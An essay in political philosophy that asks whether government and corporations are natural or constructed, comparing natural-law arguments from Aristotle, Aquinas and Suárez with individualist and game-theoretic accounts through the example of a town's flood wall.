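# Are governments and corporations natural or constructed? Natural law, the common good and the individualist view of human nature

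## What is disputed, and what "natural" can mean

Political philosophers disagree about whether governments and corporations are natural to human beings or made by them. Natural-law theorists hold that basic moral and political norms rest on human goods that reason can know and that do not depend on anyone's decision. They argue that political authority, a right to make rules that a community's members have a duty to follow, comes from what people are and need. A rival tradition, which includes Thomas Hobbes's picture of the state as an artificial man, explains government by the agreements, conventions and interests of individuals. The dispute extends to corporations, which are organised bodies that the law treats as one person, able to own property, make contracts and sue in their own name.

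Suppose a town of four hundred houses stands on a river that floods. A wall would cost each household much less than a flood would, and the council votes for a tax to build one. One householder, who did not vote for this council and never asked for a wall, refuses to pay. Why may the council make her pay?

A natural-law theorist starts from what the householders need and cannot secure separately. Somebody has to decide where the wall goes and who pays for it, and the council's right to do so follows from that necessity. Melissa Moschella, in *Ethics, Politics, and Natural Law* (2025), calls political authority natural because practical reason requires it, since a community cannot otherwise resolve its coordination problems for the common good. The council does not need the refuser's consent, though a reasonable person in her place should give it, provided the council acts justly and efficiently.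 This argument would not support a tax to build the mayor a swimming pool.

The other explanation starts from the refuser's calculation. The wall will keep her cellar dry whether or not she pays, so she does best as a free rider, someone who enjoys a shared benefit without contributing to it. If her neighbours reason the same way, no wall goes up. People who foresee this have a reason to set up a body that can make everyone pay. In the *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, Michael Taylor considers the most persuasive justification of the state to be an argument of this form, that without the state people would fail to provide themselves with certain shared benefits. The argument belongs to what economists and philosophers often treat as the individualist model, which explains institutions by the choices of separate individuals, usually assumed to be self-interested.

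Both explanations support the same tax. They differ on whether the refuser owed her neighbours anything before a council existed, and on whether the wall serves one good that the townspeople share or four hundred separate goods, each of them a dry cellar. The construction company that pours the concrete raises similar questions. Its owners and workers come and go while the company keeps its name, its debts and its contract with the town, and philosophers disagree about whether anything besides law and private bargains unites it.

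### Four senses of "natural"

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), thought no word "more ambiguous and equivocal" than "nature". He noted that people contrast the natural with the miraculous, the rare and the artificial, and that whether virtue is natural depends on which contrast they have in mind. Four senses of "natural" matter most for institutions.

| "Natural" means | "Constructed" then means | The town council |
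|---|---|---|
| Not made by human beings | Made by human beings, with or without a plan | Constructed |
| Arising from needs or impulses all humans share | Arising from local circumstance or a free choice among alternatives | Natural in so far as every society must make joint decisions; local in its form |
| Required for human life to be complete | Useful for aims that people could have without it | The two sides disagree |
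| Having authority before anyone agrees to it | Having only the authority that agreement or convention gives it | The two sides disagree |

Everyone in this debate accepts that people make institutions such as councils. Even Aristotle, who held that the city exists by nature, credited a lawgiver with founding it. Fred Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Naturalism* (2022), defends a reading on which natural inclinations bring the city about but leave it unfinished until a lawgiver supplies a constitution. People can also make things without designing them. Walkers make a footpath across a field without any of them planning it, and a convention, a pattern of behaviour that people keep because others keep it, can arise in much the same way.

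An institution can therefore be a human product and still meet a universal need. Hume took this view of the rules of property and fair dealing in *Justice, whether a natural or artificial virtue?*: "Tho' the rules of justice be artificial, they are not arbitrary." He accepted calling them laws of nature, if "natural" means common to the species. Michael Rescorla writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) that, on most theories, a convention has some alternative that would have served about as well. Traffic needs a rule because two cars cannot occupy one stretch of road, but nothing in human nature favours the right-hand side over the left. Likewise, a town needs some way of deciding, but its council may have five members or nine.

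The idea of completion is more demanding than that of a shared need. A hermit with food, shelter and good health has what a body requires, but an Aristotelian will still say that his life lacks something human. This judgment rests on the view that a thing's nature is above all its end, what it is when fully developed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presuppositions of Aristotle's Politics* traces that view to the *Physics*. Evidence that every known society has had some form of government would not prove that government completes human life, since every known society has also had disease.

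Parents have authority over a four-year-old even though she never consented to their rules. People dispute whether a state has authority in the same way or is more like a gang that collects protection money, which also acts without consent but has no authority. Moschella describes government as a human product whose authority does not depend on consent, so it is constructed in its origin but natural in its authority. Revenge, by contrast, springs from an impulse found almost everywhere, yet few people would conclude that an avenger has a right to be obeyed, so getting from a shared impulse to a duty of obedience takes further argument. Hume warned against any system that equates virtue with the natural, because heroic virtue is as unusual as brutality.

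Something can be "constructed" and still be real. Rescorla points out that property rights and the value of money may be due largely to convention, yet few philosophers would deny that statements about them are true or false. The refuser owns her house, even if human rules make it hers.

### Three claims that go by the name of individualism

Critics of the individualist model attack claims about motives, choice and value at different times, as if anyone who held one of these claims had to hold all three. Egoism is the claim about motives, that people ultimately aim only at their own interest. In the rational-choice model, each individual picks the option that best satisfies his or her own consistent preferences, whatever those preferences are for. The claim about value is that only individuals' interests count, so a town or a nation has no good beyond the good of its people.

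A cynical patriot may hold egoism without the rest. He thinks his countrymen care only about themselves but are too impulsive to pursue even their own interests consistently. He wants the state to drill them for the greatness of the nation, which he values for its own sake. An economist may use the rational-choice model alone. The voters in her model have consistent preferences, many of them for the welfare of grandchildren or strangers, and she believes a wild river is worth preserving even if no person gains from it. A utilitarian may hold that only the pleasures and pains of individuals matter, while thinking that people are often generous and seldom consistent.

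Because egoism and the rational-choice model are separate claims, experiments in which people behave generously would count against egoism but leave much of the model intact. Steven Kuhn, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), observes that people who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may each achieve less than if they had not pursued them individually. Suppose one neighbour gives every spare pound to a hospice and another gives hers to a school. Each serves her cause best by letting the other pay for the wall they both need, so the wall may fail for lack of money even though neither is selfish.

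The claim about value does not divide the two camps neatly either. Moschella holds that political community ultimately aims at the flourishing of its members, which sounds close to what many liberals believe. Maximilian Jaede's *The Concept of the Common Good* cites the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who after the Second World War rejected both the idea that the common good is just a collection of private goods and the idea that it belongs to a whole that sacrifices its parts, as a hive sacrifices its bees. The theories that plainly deny that only individuals count are those that define the common good by the nation's own higher purpose.

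### Common good, public good and total welfare

The common good is what members of a community have reason to pursue together because it is good for all of them as members. Philosophers dispute its exact nature. In *The Common Good* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024), Waheed Hussain and Margaret Kohn apply the term to certain shared interests and to the facilities that serve them, such as courts, parks and clean air. They say members have an obligation to one another to maintain these facilities.

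In economics, a public good is one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. The flood wall qualifies because it protects the refuser along with everyone else. A landowner who builds a dyke to save his orchard also supplies a public good if the dyke happens to protect the cottages behind it, even if he never thought about the cottagers. Conversely, Hussain and Kohn count museums and support for universities as part of the common good, although a museum can charge for entry and many citizens will never enter a university.

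Total welfare differs from both because it is defined without reference to people's relationships with one another. If a breach in the town's wall would spare a larger city downstream, a strict maximiser of welfare opens the breach, and the townspeople's obligations to one another do not count in themselves. Hussain and Kohn make a similar point about theories that give priority to the worst off: such a theory could require a parent to harm her own child for a slightly larger gain elsewhere. Welfare theorists can reply with John Stuart Mill's view that citizens should care about their common affairs because a society of such citizens does best overall. The common good then keeps a place in the theory, justified by its contribution to total welfare.

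A person can accept a common good without being a natural-law theorist. Hussain and Kohn group John Finnis, a leading natural-law philosopher, with Aristotle, because both think the common interest lies in taking part in a shared activity. They also include John Locke and John Rawls, who think citizens share an interest in being free to lead their own private lives. The obligation is the more contentious part of the definition. A sceptic can agree that the wall benefits everyone but deny that living behind it makes people owe one another any special concern.

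Hussain and Kohn challenge that sceptic by asking whether anything is missing from a private society, whose members care only about their own lives. The members need not be egoists, since they may love their families and friends, but they don't care how an election affects citizens they do not know or whether the laws are fair. Every public post is still filled, because high salaries attract judges and legislators, and mutual surveillance gives them private reasons to do their duties. In such a town, the inspector walks the flood wall every week because he wants his pay and knows that someone is watching.

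Philosophers in the common-good tradition object to the private society, and some of them give the practical reason that duty and reward will eventually conflict. When President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, Richardson resigned instead, which hurt his career. This is a serious concern about real governments, but it does not quite answer the example, which stipulates that private incentives are enough to fill the posts. Another argument does apply to the example, and it compares citizens with parents. Parents who feed their children only to avoid a fine have failed them in some way, even though the children eat, and a judge who rules correctly only for her salary fails her fellow citizens in a similar way. Hussain and Kohn concede that the political bond is less intimate than the family one. A reader who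 thinks that strangers owe each other only correct conduct may see nothing wrong with the private society.

### Three games

The kind of choice householders face partly determines whether the town needs a power to tax or only a public meeting. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes these choices with tables of payoffs. In the illustrative example below, a wall is finished only if two households each build half. Each half costs its builder 3, and the finished wall is worth 4 to each household. The first number in every cell is the payoff to the household on the left.

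Suppose first that half a wall keeps out half the floods, and so is worth 2 to each household. The households then face a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Neighbour builds | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Do not build** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the neighbour builds, a household gets 2 by holding back and 1 by building. If the neighbour doesn't build, the household gets 0 by holding back and −1 by building. Holding back is better either way, so neither builds, and both get 0 when they could have had 1. Kuhn gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) is for joint cooperation, P (punishment) is for joint defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) is for cooperating alone.

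The problem gets worse as the group grows. In the public goods game, the many-player version of the problem, people pay into a pot that grows by some factor before everyone shares it equally. With four hundred households and a pot that grows tenfold, a household gets back only two and a half pence from each pound it gives, although if every household gave a pound, each would get back ten pounds.

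If the river instead pours through any gap, half a wall is worth nothing. The households are then in an assurance game, even though the costs and the value of the finished wall are the same as before.

| | Neighbour builds | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| **Do not build** | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

Each household wants to build if the other will, so neither has a reason to free-ride, but each would rather save its money than build alone. If p is the chance that the neighbour builds, a household gains on average from building only when p − 3(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must be above three quarters. Both households may therefore do nothing, even though they would gladly build together, because neither is confident enough that the other will build.

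In a coordination problem, both households have decided to build the wall and only need to choose the same line for it. Either line will work, but if they build their halves on different lines, the wall will protect nobody.

| | Neighbour builds by the river | Neighbour builds by the road |
|---|---|---|
| **Build by the river** | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| **Build by the road** | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

Once both households expect a line, neither gains by departing from it. Rescorla explains that the philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on recurring problems of this kind.

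Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared public goods whose supply is the sum of everyone's contributions with "weakest-link" goods, whose supply equals the smallest contribution. His example of a weakest-link good was flood defence on Anarchia, a low island where the sea comes in over the lowest dyke. He found that voluntary contributions undersupply weakest-link goods less severely, and he used this to explain why disasters bring out so much apparently unselfish behaviour. When survival depends on everyone doing his part, self-interest gives each person a reason to do it. If he is right, some conduct that looks like evidence against egoism is consistent with it.

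Michael Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that an islander who distrusts his neighbour can build a dyke around his own land. His land then need not flood when the neighbour's does, so the example does not fit the theory. Brooks also finds a different reason for acting together, unrelated to free riding. A joint dyke can be shorter than separate ones. If two owners split a square island in half and build separately, the first needs a dyke three times the length of the island's side to enclose his half, and the second needs another two lengths to complete hers. A joint dyke around the shore would take four lengths instead of five.

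Jon Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, argues that the right model depends on the good and on the group. He gives the example of neighbours who share a snowbound road, which any one of them could clear but each would rather somebody else did. The argument Taylor describes is strongest where people face a prisoner's dilemma, because there a person gains by refusing to contribute, and a compulsory tax changes her calculation. Moschella uses "coordination problems" more broadly than game theorists do, because she also expects government to supply public goods. In the game theorists' narrower sense, a householder who ignores the council's line for the wall floods herself as well as her neighbour, so the council has little need to threaten her.

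## The natural-law case that political community follows from human nature

Natural-law theorists claim that living under a government belongs to human nature. This is a stronger claim than that people want government because it is useful. A town's need for a flood wall explains why its people would want a council, but people also want roofs and fire insurance, so wanting a council does not show that living under one belongs to human nature. The classic statement of the natural-law claim is in Aristotle's *Politics* (Book I, chapter 2), which discusses the *polis*, a small self-governing community such as Athens or Sparta. The word is usually translated "city" or "city-state".

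### From household to city

Aristotle proposes to understand the city by watching it grow from its smallest parts. With its premises separated, the argument runs as follows.

1. A man and a woman unite to have children. They do so from a natural desire, which human beings share with animals and plants, and not from deliberate purpose.
2. From this union, together with that of master and slave, comes the household, which supplies everyday wants.
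3. Several households form a village when they aim at more than daily needs.
4. Several villages form a city when together they are large enough to be nearly or quite self-sufficient. The city comes into existence for the sake of life and continues for the sake of a good life.
5. The city is the end of these earlier communities.
6. The nature of a thing is its end, meaning what it is when fully developed.
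7. The earlier communities are natural, and therefore the city is natural too.

The first four steps read as history, but the conclusion rests on the premises about ends. Aristotle's examples of things with a nature include a man and a horse. The comparison between a city and a growing animal is loose, because a foal becomes a horse, whereas households continue to exist within the city. "End" can also mean only the last stage, which for a horse is decay. Aristotle guards against this reading by adding that the end of a thing is what is best, and that self-sufficiency is best.

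The argument then depends largely on what self-sufficiency means. Kamtekar and Reid (2024) write in *Aristotle's Social and Political Philosophy* that in Aristotle's description of the best city it means economic sustainability, which is different from having whatever by itself makes life worth living. If the economic standard is right, the city has no special place. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who did most to bring Aristotle's politics into Christian thought, applied the same standard and ranked the province above the city because a province can better defend itself. A modern country that imports its grain would not meet the standard at all. If the standard is instead a complete human life, the fifth premise already assumes that such a life includes politics, and Aristotle needs a separate argument for that.

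### Speech and the severed hand

Aristotle's argument from speech that political community is natural does not depend on how cities grew. Many animals have a voice, which they use to signal pleasure and pain. Only human beings have speech, which lets them tell one another what is useful or harmful, and so what is just or unjust. Aristotle holds that nature makes nothing in vain, and that the association of beings who share this sense of justice "makes a family and a state". He concludes that man is more of a political animal than the bee, a comparison that Hobbes later used to argue against him.

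Kamtekar and Reid use the argument to explain why people who naturally want company should judge cases and hold office together when they could play sports and go to the theatre. They answer on Aristotle's behalf that the distinctive human capacity is to value things and communicate about their value, and that holding office lets people improve and exercise it. The argument still has a weakness, because Aristotle's sentence refers to the family as well as the state. Three families who share a well can argue about whose turn it is, and whether the last turn was fair, without any magistrates. Speech is good evidence that people need a community with common standards of justice. To show that they need a city, Aristotle has to add that people use their distinctive capacity fully only when they deliberate about the affairs of a whole community.

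Aristotle also claims that the city is prior to the household and the individual, and he explains this by comparing a person to a hand. When the body is dead, the hand is a hand in name only, like one carved from stone, because it can no longer do a hand's work. An individual alone is not self-sufficient either, and so stands to the city as a part to a whole. Taken strongly, this would mean that a person outside a city is no longer really human. That is hard to believe of a castaway, who still reasons and knows right from wrong, and Aristotle himself makes an exception for people who lack a city by accident. Kamtekar and Reid prefer a modest reading, on which the individual would not be a citizen without the city, and the family would not prepare people for citizenship. This is true, but no one can be a member of a club that doesn't exist either, so the comparison has force only if being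 a citizen is part of living well.

An example from Kamtekar and Reid, who suppose that gods could rule human beings, can test whether a reader believes that political activity is good for those who engage in it. The gods would rule better, and Aristotle does think that a sufficiently superior ruler should rule. Yet if political activity is good for those who engage in it, it remains good even when someone else is better at it. A reader who would hand the work to the gods without regret regards government as a service, and opponents of natural law can also explain why people want services.

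### Keyt's objection

In 1987 the philosopher David Keyt argued that Aristotle cannot consistently say that the city exists by nature. Depew (1989), in *Does Aristotle's Political Philosophy Rest on a Contradiction?*, reduces the difficulty to three propositions to which Keyt thinks Aristotle is committed:

- The city is a natural entity, which comes to be and exists by nature.
- A city comes to be when a legislator, by political art, imposes a constitution on a population.
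- Whatever arises by nature cannot also be something that rational art has produced.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. The first is the conclusion of the argument above. The same chapter supports the second, since Aristotle there calls the first founder of a city the greatest of benefactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Political Theory* (1998) fits this founder into Aristotle's scheme of four causes. A potter (the agent) gives clay (the material) the shape of a cup (the form) so that it can hold a drink (the purpose). Likewise, a lawgiver such as Solon of Athens gives a population and its territory a constitution so that the citizens can live well. The third proposition rests on the *Physics*, where Aristotle says that a natural thing has an internal source of motion and rest, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak, while a craft product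 needs something outside it to set it in motion, as clay needs a potter to become a cup.

Keyt called the claim that the city exists by nature "a blunder at the very root of Aristotle's political philosophy", according to *Nature and Justice* (2017), a review of his collected essays in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review. Aristotle's claim that the city is prior by nature to the household has a similar problem. In the *Metaphysics*, what is prior by nature can exist without what is posterior, and by that test the household is prior to the city.

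Depew rejects the proposition about the legislator. He thinks Keyt relies too much on a single founding act, when people act intentionally throughout the life of a city. These actions contribute to the city's progress towards a good life, which Depew describes as a natural process. His account is a more believable history of constitutions, since successive generations usually alter them. But the conflict remains, because something that many people shape in turn is still a product of craft.

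Kamtekar and Reid, who draw on work by Fred Miller, question the opposition between nature and art. Human nature is rational, so what people make by reasoning need not be contrary to nature or outside it. Aristotle counts spiders' webs and birds' nests as natural, although no web contains a source of its own growth. On this reading, the city exists by nature because it fulfils human nature. Kamtekar and Reid add that, strictly speaking, Aristotle says only that it is natural for spiders to make webs. This matters because, if a thing is natural whenever its maker has a natural capacity to make it, shoes and thumbscrews are both natural. A defender of this reading has to restrict "natural" to products that people need to live well.

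Nederman (1994), in *The Puzzle of the Political Animal*, offers a reason to consider the city natural. He argues that human beings can live according to their nature only if a city's laws and institutions educate them systematically. Aquinas thought along similar lines in his commentary on the *Politics*. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Aquinas* explains, he held that political society is natural in the way that moral virtue is, not in the way that the five senses are. People don't have to learn to see, but they acquire virtue only by education and practice, even though they are inclined to it. Similarly, they have to build and maintain political societies by their own effort.

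The Bryn Mawr reviewer doubts that Aristotle meant to prove so much. Aristotle makes little use of nature outside the first book of the *Politics*, and he describes the city's growth to show that ruling fellow citizens differs in kind from ruling a household or slaves. Translation has also made the contradiction look starker. Benjamin Jowett's version calls the state "a creation of nature", as though people had not made it, while a more literal translation, *Aristotle's Politics*, places the city "among the things that exist by nature".

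Keyt's objection refutes the view that a city grows as an oak does, but not the view that political life completes human beings, because a lawgiver can help to bring about something that completes them, just as a teacher can. Political life can still be called natural in this second sense, but the claim is only as strong as Aristotle's account of living well. A person who thinks that friends, work and music are enough for a full life will not accept it. The argument also leaves authority unexplained, since a citizen could agree that political life is good for her and still ask why she has a duty to obey.

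### From society to government

Aquinas comes closer to an answer in *De Regno* (translated 1949), a short work on kingship written for the king of Cyprus. He argues that human beings need guidance because they pursue their end in many different ways, just as a ship driven by changing winds needs a pilot to reach port. If a man were meant to live alone, his own reason would be enough to guide him and he would be his own king, under God, but Aquinas gives several reasons why he is not.

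Other animals have fur, claws, horns or at least the speed to flee. Human beings have reason and hands instead, but no one can make everything he needs alone. People also lack the instinctive knowledge that other animals have. A sheep recognises the wolf as its enemy without being taught, and some animals know which herbs will cure them. People know what is good for them only in general terms and must work out the details by reasoning. No one can work out all of them, so one person studies medicine and another something else. Speech lets them share what they learn. A dog can express anger by barking, but people can tell each other what they think. The argument from limited knowledge has held up better than the argument from physical weakness, because wealth and machines have made up for weak bodies, while the growth of knowledge has left each person with a smaller share of it.

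Aquinas needs a further step to get from society to government. He argues that a group whose members each look after their own interest will break up unless some agency looks after what belongs to all, just as a body would disintegrate without a general force that maintains the good of all its members. He also reasons that private concerns divide people while common ones unite them, and that different effects must have different causes. So besides whatever moves each person towards his own good, something must move them all towards the common good.

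Language is a difficult case for this principle. It is a common possession that everyone relies on in their private business, and Aquinas treats speech as the plainest sign that people are meant for society. Yet a language can last for centuries with nobody in charge of it, because people who want their neighbours to understand them use the same words their neighbours do. Convention can therefore maintain a common possession without the ruler Aquinas thinks is needed. His defender can reply that a flood wall is different. Someone has to decide where it will go before the spring, and anyone whose field would be left unprotected will object, so custom will not settle the matter in time. This is a good reply, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that societies need some way to make binding decisions about matters that custom leaves open.

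Aquinas first states his conclusion almost as modestly, asking only for "some means by which the group may be governed". Two chapters later he prefers monarchy, partly because one heart moves the body, one king rules the bees and one God rules the universe. The bee example is weak, because the "king" is a queen who lays eggs and doesn't direct the other bees. His argument from experience is better. He says that places without a single ruler suffer from dissension, though he also believes that one unjust ruler does more harm than many unjust rulers governing together.

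A need for government does not give any particular person the right to govern. Survivors in a lifeboat may need a captain without being bound to obey the first man who claims the title. Aquinas says that rule is just when it directs free people to the common good, while a tyrant seeks his private good. This standard can rule out a captain who keeps the water for himself, but it doesn't determine which of two honest candidates should be captain.

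### Whether the innocent would need rulers

In *De Regno* the group scatters because each person looks after his own interest. That might suggest that government is a remedy for selfishness and that good people could do without it. Christian writers examined this possibility by asking whether anyone would have ruled over others if Adam and Eve had never sinned.

In *City of God*, written in the early fifth century, Augustine appears to deny that political rule is natural. He argues that God gave human beings dominion over fish, birds and beasts, but not over one another, and that this is why the righteous men of the earliest times were shepherds of cattle and not kings of men. Most of the chapter containing this argument concerns slavery, which Augustine considers a punishment for sin. He writes that by nature no one is the slave either of man or of sin.

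In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas quotes Augustine on dominion as an objection and replies by distinguishing two kinds of mastership. The master of a slave uses him for the master's own benefit. Because everyone wants his own good for himself, this must be painful to the slave, so it could not have existed in the state of innocence, where there was no suffering. The ruler of free people directs them towards their own welfare or the common good, and Aquinas thinks such rule would have existed even among the innocent, for two reasons. First, people would still have lived together, and because many people aim at many things, somebody must attend to the common good. Second, if some surpassed others in knowledge and virtue, it would have been fitting for them to use these gifts for the others' benefit. In support, he quotes the opening sentence of the same chapter of Augustine that the objection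 comes from.

The first of these reasons improves on the argument about scattering because it does not assume that anyone is selfish. Two generous neighbours who want to build the flood wall along different lines have a coordination problem that more generosity will not solve. It is less clear that they need a ruler. Aquinas cites Augustine's remark that just men command by "the service of counsel", but people are free to decline counsel, and perfectly good neighbours might choose the line by drawing lots.

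The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez (1548–1617) discussed at unusual length whether political life would have existed without sin, in a chapter published in English as *Political Life in the State of Innocence* (2012). Its translator, Matthew Gaetano, notes that Augustine and Aquinas both traced coercive government, war and private property to sin, and he cites John Kilcullen's view that the difference between their positions is "merely verbal". That view slightly overstates their agreement. Aquinas agrees with Augustine if Augustine objects only to slavery, but Augustine's contrast between shepherds and kings concerns kingship as well. They still disagree about whether there would be a political office to direct people who don't need to be threatened.

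Suárez first gives the strongest case he can against such an office. Without sin, there would be no enemies to repel, no sick people to help and no injuries to redress, and each family could supply itself. Friendly contact between households would satisfy the human liking for company. He replies that people value a shared civil life for its own sake, not only for the help it provides. They would also differ in learning and experience, so the better informed would need a community in which to teach the rest. He therefore allows a power to direct people but not to coerce them. James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, later wrote that no government would be necessary if men were angels. Suárez, who believed that angels have ranks and superiors, concluded that even sinless people would need government.

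### Consent and natural power in Suárez

In *De Legibus* (1612), Suárez also asks how some people can have the right to bind others by law when all are by nature free and subject only to their creator. As Schwartz (2018) reconstructs his answer in *Francisco Suárez acerca do consentimento e da obrigação política*, everyone is born capable of becoming subject to a prince, but nobody is born subject to one, much as nobody is born married. Separate families lack many of the trades and much of the knowledge that human life requires, and they cannot keep the peace among themselves. So they have good reason to form a larger community, and no community lasts unless something in it provides for its common good.

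Suárez argues that people must choose to form a political community, even when they already have a reason to. In his chapter on innocence, he describes two or three families, or monasteries, living close together in the desert. They may become friends, but they remain an accidental collection. To become one political body, they must make a pact, express or tacit, to help one another, and must accept some superior. The community comes from human will, but its power over its members follows naturally from its being a political community. Similarly, a child's right to govern its own body does not come from its parents' choice to have it. Suárez adds that God gives civil power to the whole people, and that kings hold it only through human decision. Decock reads this account as an attempt to temper the ambitions of absolutist princes.

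In Suárez's theory, people consent to form a community, and the community then consents to a ruler. Scholars disagree about what the first consent does. The historian Otto Gierke held that, for Suárez, consent creates the community, but the community's control over its members does not then depend on their wills, so Suárez should not count as a social contract theorist. Schwartz argues that Suárez should count as one. On Schwartz's reading, the community's right to govern itself follows from its nature, but the citizens' obligation comes from their consent.

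On Gierke's reading of Suárez, the householder who refuses to pay for the flood wall owes the tax because she belongs to the town and towns have the power to tax. On Schwartz's reading, she must also have undertaken the duties of a member. Schwartz's reading fits better with natural freedom, but he grants that consent is almost absent from the chapter in which Suárez justifies political subjection. He explains that the chapter is meant to show only that subjection is no less natural than its absence. Both readings have difficulty with tacit consent. Suárez imagines that Adam's descendants might gradually have made him king without any express agreement. If going along with a government is enough, it is hard to tell a people that consented from one that merely got used to its rulers.

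Suárez held that a father's rule ends when his son reaches maturity and that Adam had no natural right to govern a political community. The English royalist Robert Filmer, by contrast, derived the authority of kings from Adam's authority as a father. Filmer mocked the idea that children became free by leaving home, since Adam probably lived in a cottage or a tent and could hardly have housed them all. But Suárez's argument depends on the son's maturity, not on where he lives. John Locke later defended the same distinction between fathers and magistrates.

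### Slavery and the subjection of women

Aristotle's argument begins with two natural unions, that of man and woman and that of master and slave. He defends the second over several chapters, claiming that some people can follow reason in others without possessing it themselves, and that slavery is beneficial and just for them. He also claims that the male is by nature superior and rules the female. If reasoning about nature led Aristotle to these conclusions, a critic may fairly ask why anyone should rely on it to justify the state.

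The argument that the city is natural does not need slavery. Suárez shows this by describing how communities would grow in a world without sin. He keeps the union of man and woman and the birth of children, drops the master and the slave, and still arrives at villages and cities. Aristotle's defence of slavery is also weak. He admits that nature often gives slaves the bodies of free men and free men the bodies of slaves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that he offers no evidence that natural slaves cannot deliberate, and no reason why a master should not rule such people for their own sake. Kamtekar and Reid reject the assumption that anyone exists by nature for anyone else. Keyt thinks Aristotle blundered about the city, but argues that slavery and the exclusion of women contradict Aristotle's own principles. The Bryn Mawr reviewer finds Keyt's six pages on the subject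 unpersuasive.

Christian natural lawyers changed the premise. If slavery is a punishment for sin, as Augustine held, or the use of one person for another's benefit, as Aquinas defined it, it cannot be part of what completes human life. But they did not conclude that owners must free their slaves. Augustine repeated the apostle's instruction that slaves should serve their masters heartily. Suárez called liberty natural to man but believed that natural law permits slavery in some circumstances. He assigned the practice to the law of nations, a branch of human law.

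The distinction between slavery and government helped women even less, because it permits rule over free people for their own good, and Aristotle had already described a husband's rule over his wife as being for her sake. Better knowledge of women's abilities refutes him here. Kamtekar and Reid trace his view that office belongs to leisured men to false beliefs about who can judge and govern, and they find nothing in that work that would justify it. Without those beliefs, his own account of human nature gives women as strong a claim to political life as men have. Farmers and craftsmen, whom he excluded because he thought their work left them too little leisure and damaged their minds, can make a similar argument.

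A more serious objection is that if political life completes human beings, people who live without a state may seem incomplete. In the sixteenth century the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda applied this idea to American peoples among whom the Castilians had found no state organisation. According to Boceta Fernández, in *El derecho natural comunitario y la comunidad prepolítica*, he regarded them as slaves by nature, with no right to property or to their own government. Boceta Fernández finds an answer in Suárez's view that communities have natural rights before they have states. Suárez can give this answer because he thinks people are born free and merely capable of political subjection, so a people without a prince lacks nothing that belongs to it as human. The answer is harder to give for anyone who agrees with Aristotle that a man who by nature has no city is either bad or more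 than human.

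## The common good and why it is said to need authority

Natural-law theorists usually argue that citizens have a duty to obey because the common good requires someone to make binding decisions. Murphy (2005) notes that Aquinas uses the common good to define law, to explain why people need political authority and must obey it, and to decide what form that authority should take. Later natural-law theorists also start from the common good but disagree about what it is. Murphy thinks anyone building a natural-law theory of politics must address this disagreement, because the rival conceptions will almost certainly lead to different conclusions about the source and limits of authority.

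### What an honest court is good for

Suppose a roofer mends a stranger's roof and the stranger refuses to pay. The town's honest court hears both men and orders payment. Murphy distinguishes three conceptions of the common good, which differ on what the town gains from its court.

On the instrumental conception, the common good is a set of conditions that help people to pursue good lives. A court matters because it lets a roofer work for strangers without hiring thugs to collect his fees, and spend his evenings with his children. John Finnis, the best-known defender of this view, also attributes it to Aquinas in *Public Good* (1998). He argues that families and friendships are good in themselves, while people need a state to protect them from violence and fraud and to maintain a fair and stable system for using and exchanging resources, because they cannot do these things well alone. An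 essay in Public Discourse takes the same side and compares the state's benefits with those of a friend who can collect you from the airport. Friends would be worth having even if none of them could drive, but on this conception a court, like the lift, is valuable because it is useful.

Murphy defends the aggregative conception, on which the common good is the good of all the members taken together. It includes the roofer's livelihood, the customer's dry bedroom, and everything else that makes the townspeople's lives go well. The court helps produce this good but is not part of it.

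On the distinctive conception, the common good belongs to the community itself. For example, when a town's court gives a fair judgment, the town deals justly with its members, and this is a good that belongs to the town. George Duke defends this conception in *The Distinctive Common Good* (2016).

The three conceptions have different implications if a rich eccentric offers to pay every unpaid bill in town, forever, on condition that the court closes. If the court is only a means of getting people paid, the town can accept. On the aggregative conception, the answer depends on whether being treated justly is itself one of the goods in the roofer's life. On the distinctive conception, the town would lose something even though everyone is paid, because it would no longer settle what its members owe one another.

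Finnis recognises that courts are a difficult case for him. He allows that when they restore justice, by compensation or punishment, they realise an aspect of the basic good of living in fellowship, and that to that extent the political common good is more than a means. But he argues that private people cannot do this work themselves, because a judge needs a detachment that comes only with public office. Some states in Aquinas's day let a husband kill a wife he caught in adultery, and Aquinas condemned such killings because no man is his wife's judge. He went so far as to hold that a judge must decide on the evidence legally before him, even when he privately knows that a man on trial for his life is innocent.

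### Objections to the three conceptions

Michael Pakaluk (2001) disputes both Finnis's reading of Aquinas and the view itself. Aquinas repeats Aristotle's teaching that the city exists for the sake of a good life, which sounds like more than a set of useful conditions. Pakaluk imagines homesteaders who form an association to defend their property against an outside threat. Duke adds that one of them might have to leave his own farm while it is under attack, because another position matters more to the defence of all the farms. If the association is only a means of protecting his farm, he has every reason to stay. Finnis could reply that the man has accepted his neighbours' help and owes them the same in return. That is a good reason to go, but it is based on fairness, not on the association's usefulness to him.

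Murphy objects instead that the instrumental conception depends on the aggregative one, because courts and roads are worth having only for the sake of the people whose lives they improve. He also suspects that Finnis chose a thin conception because Finnis wanted a limited government. In a passage Duke quotes, Murphy replies that "we should not have to pare down the theory of the good" to get an argument against paternalism.

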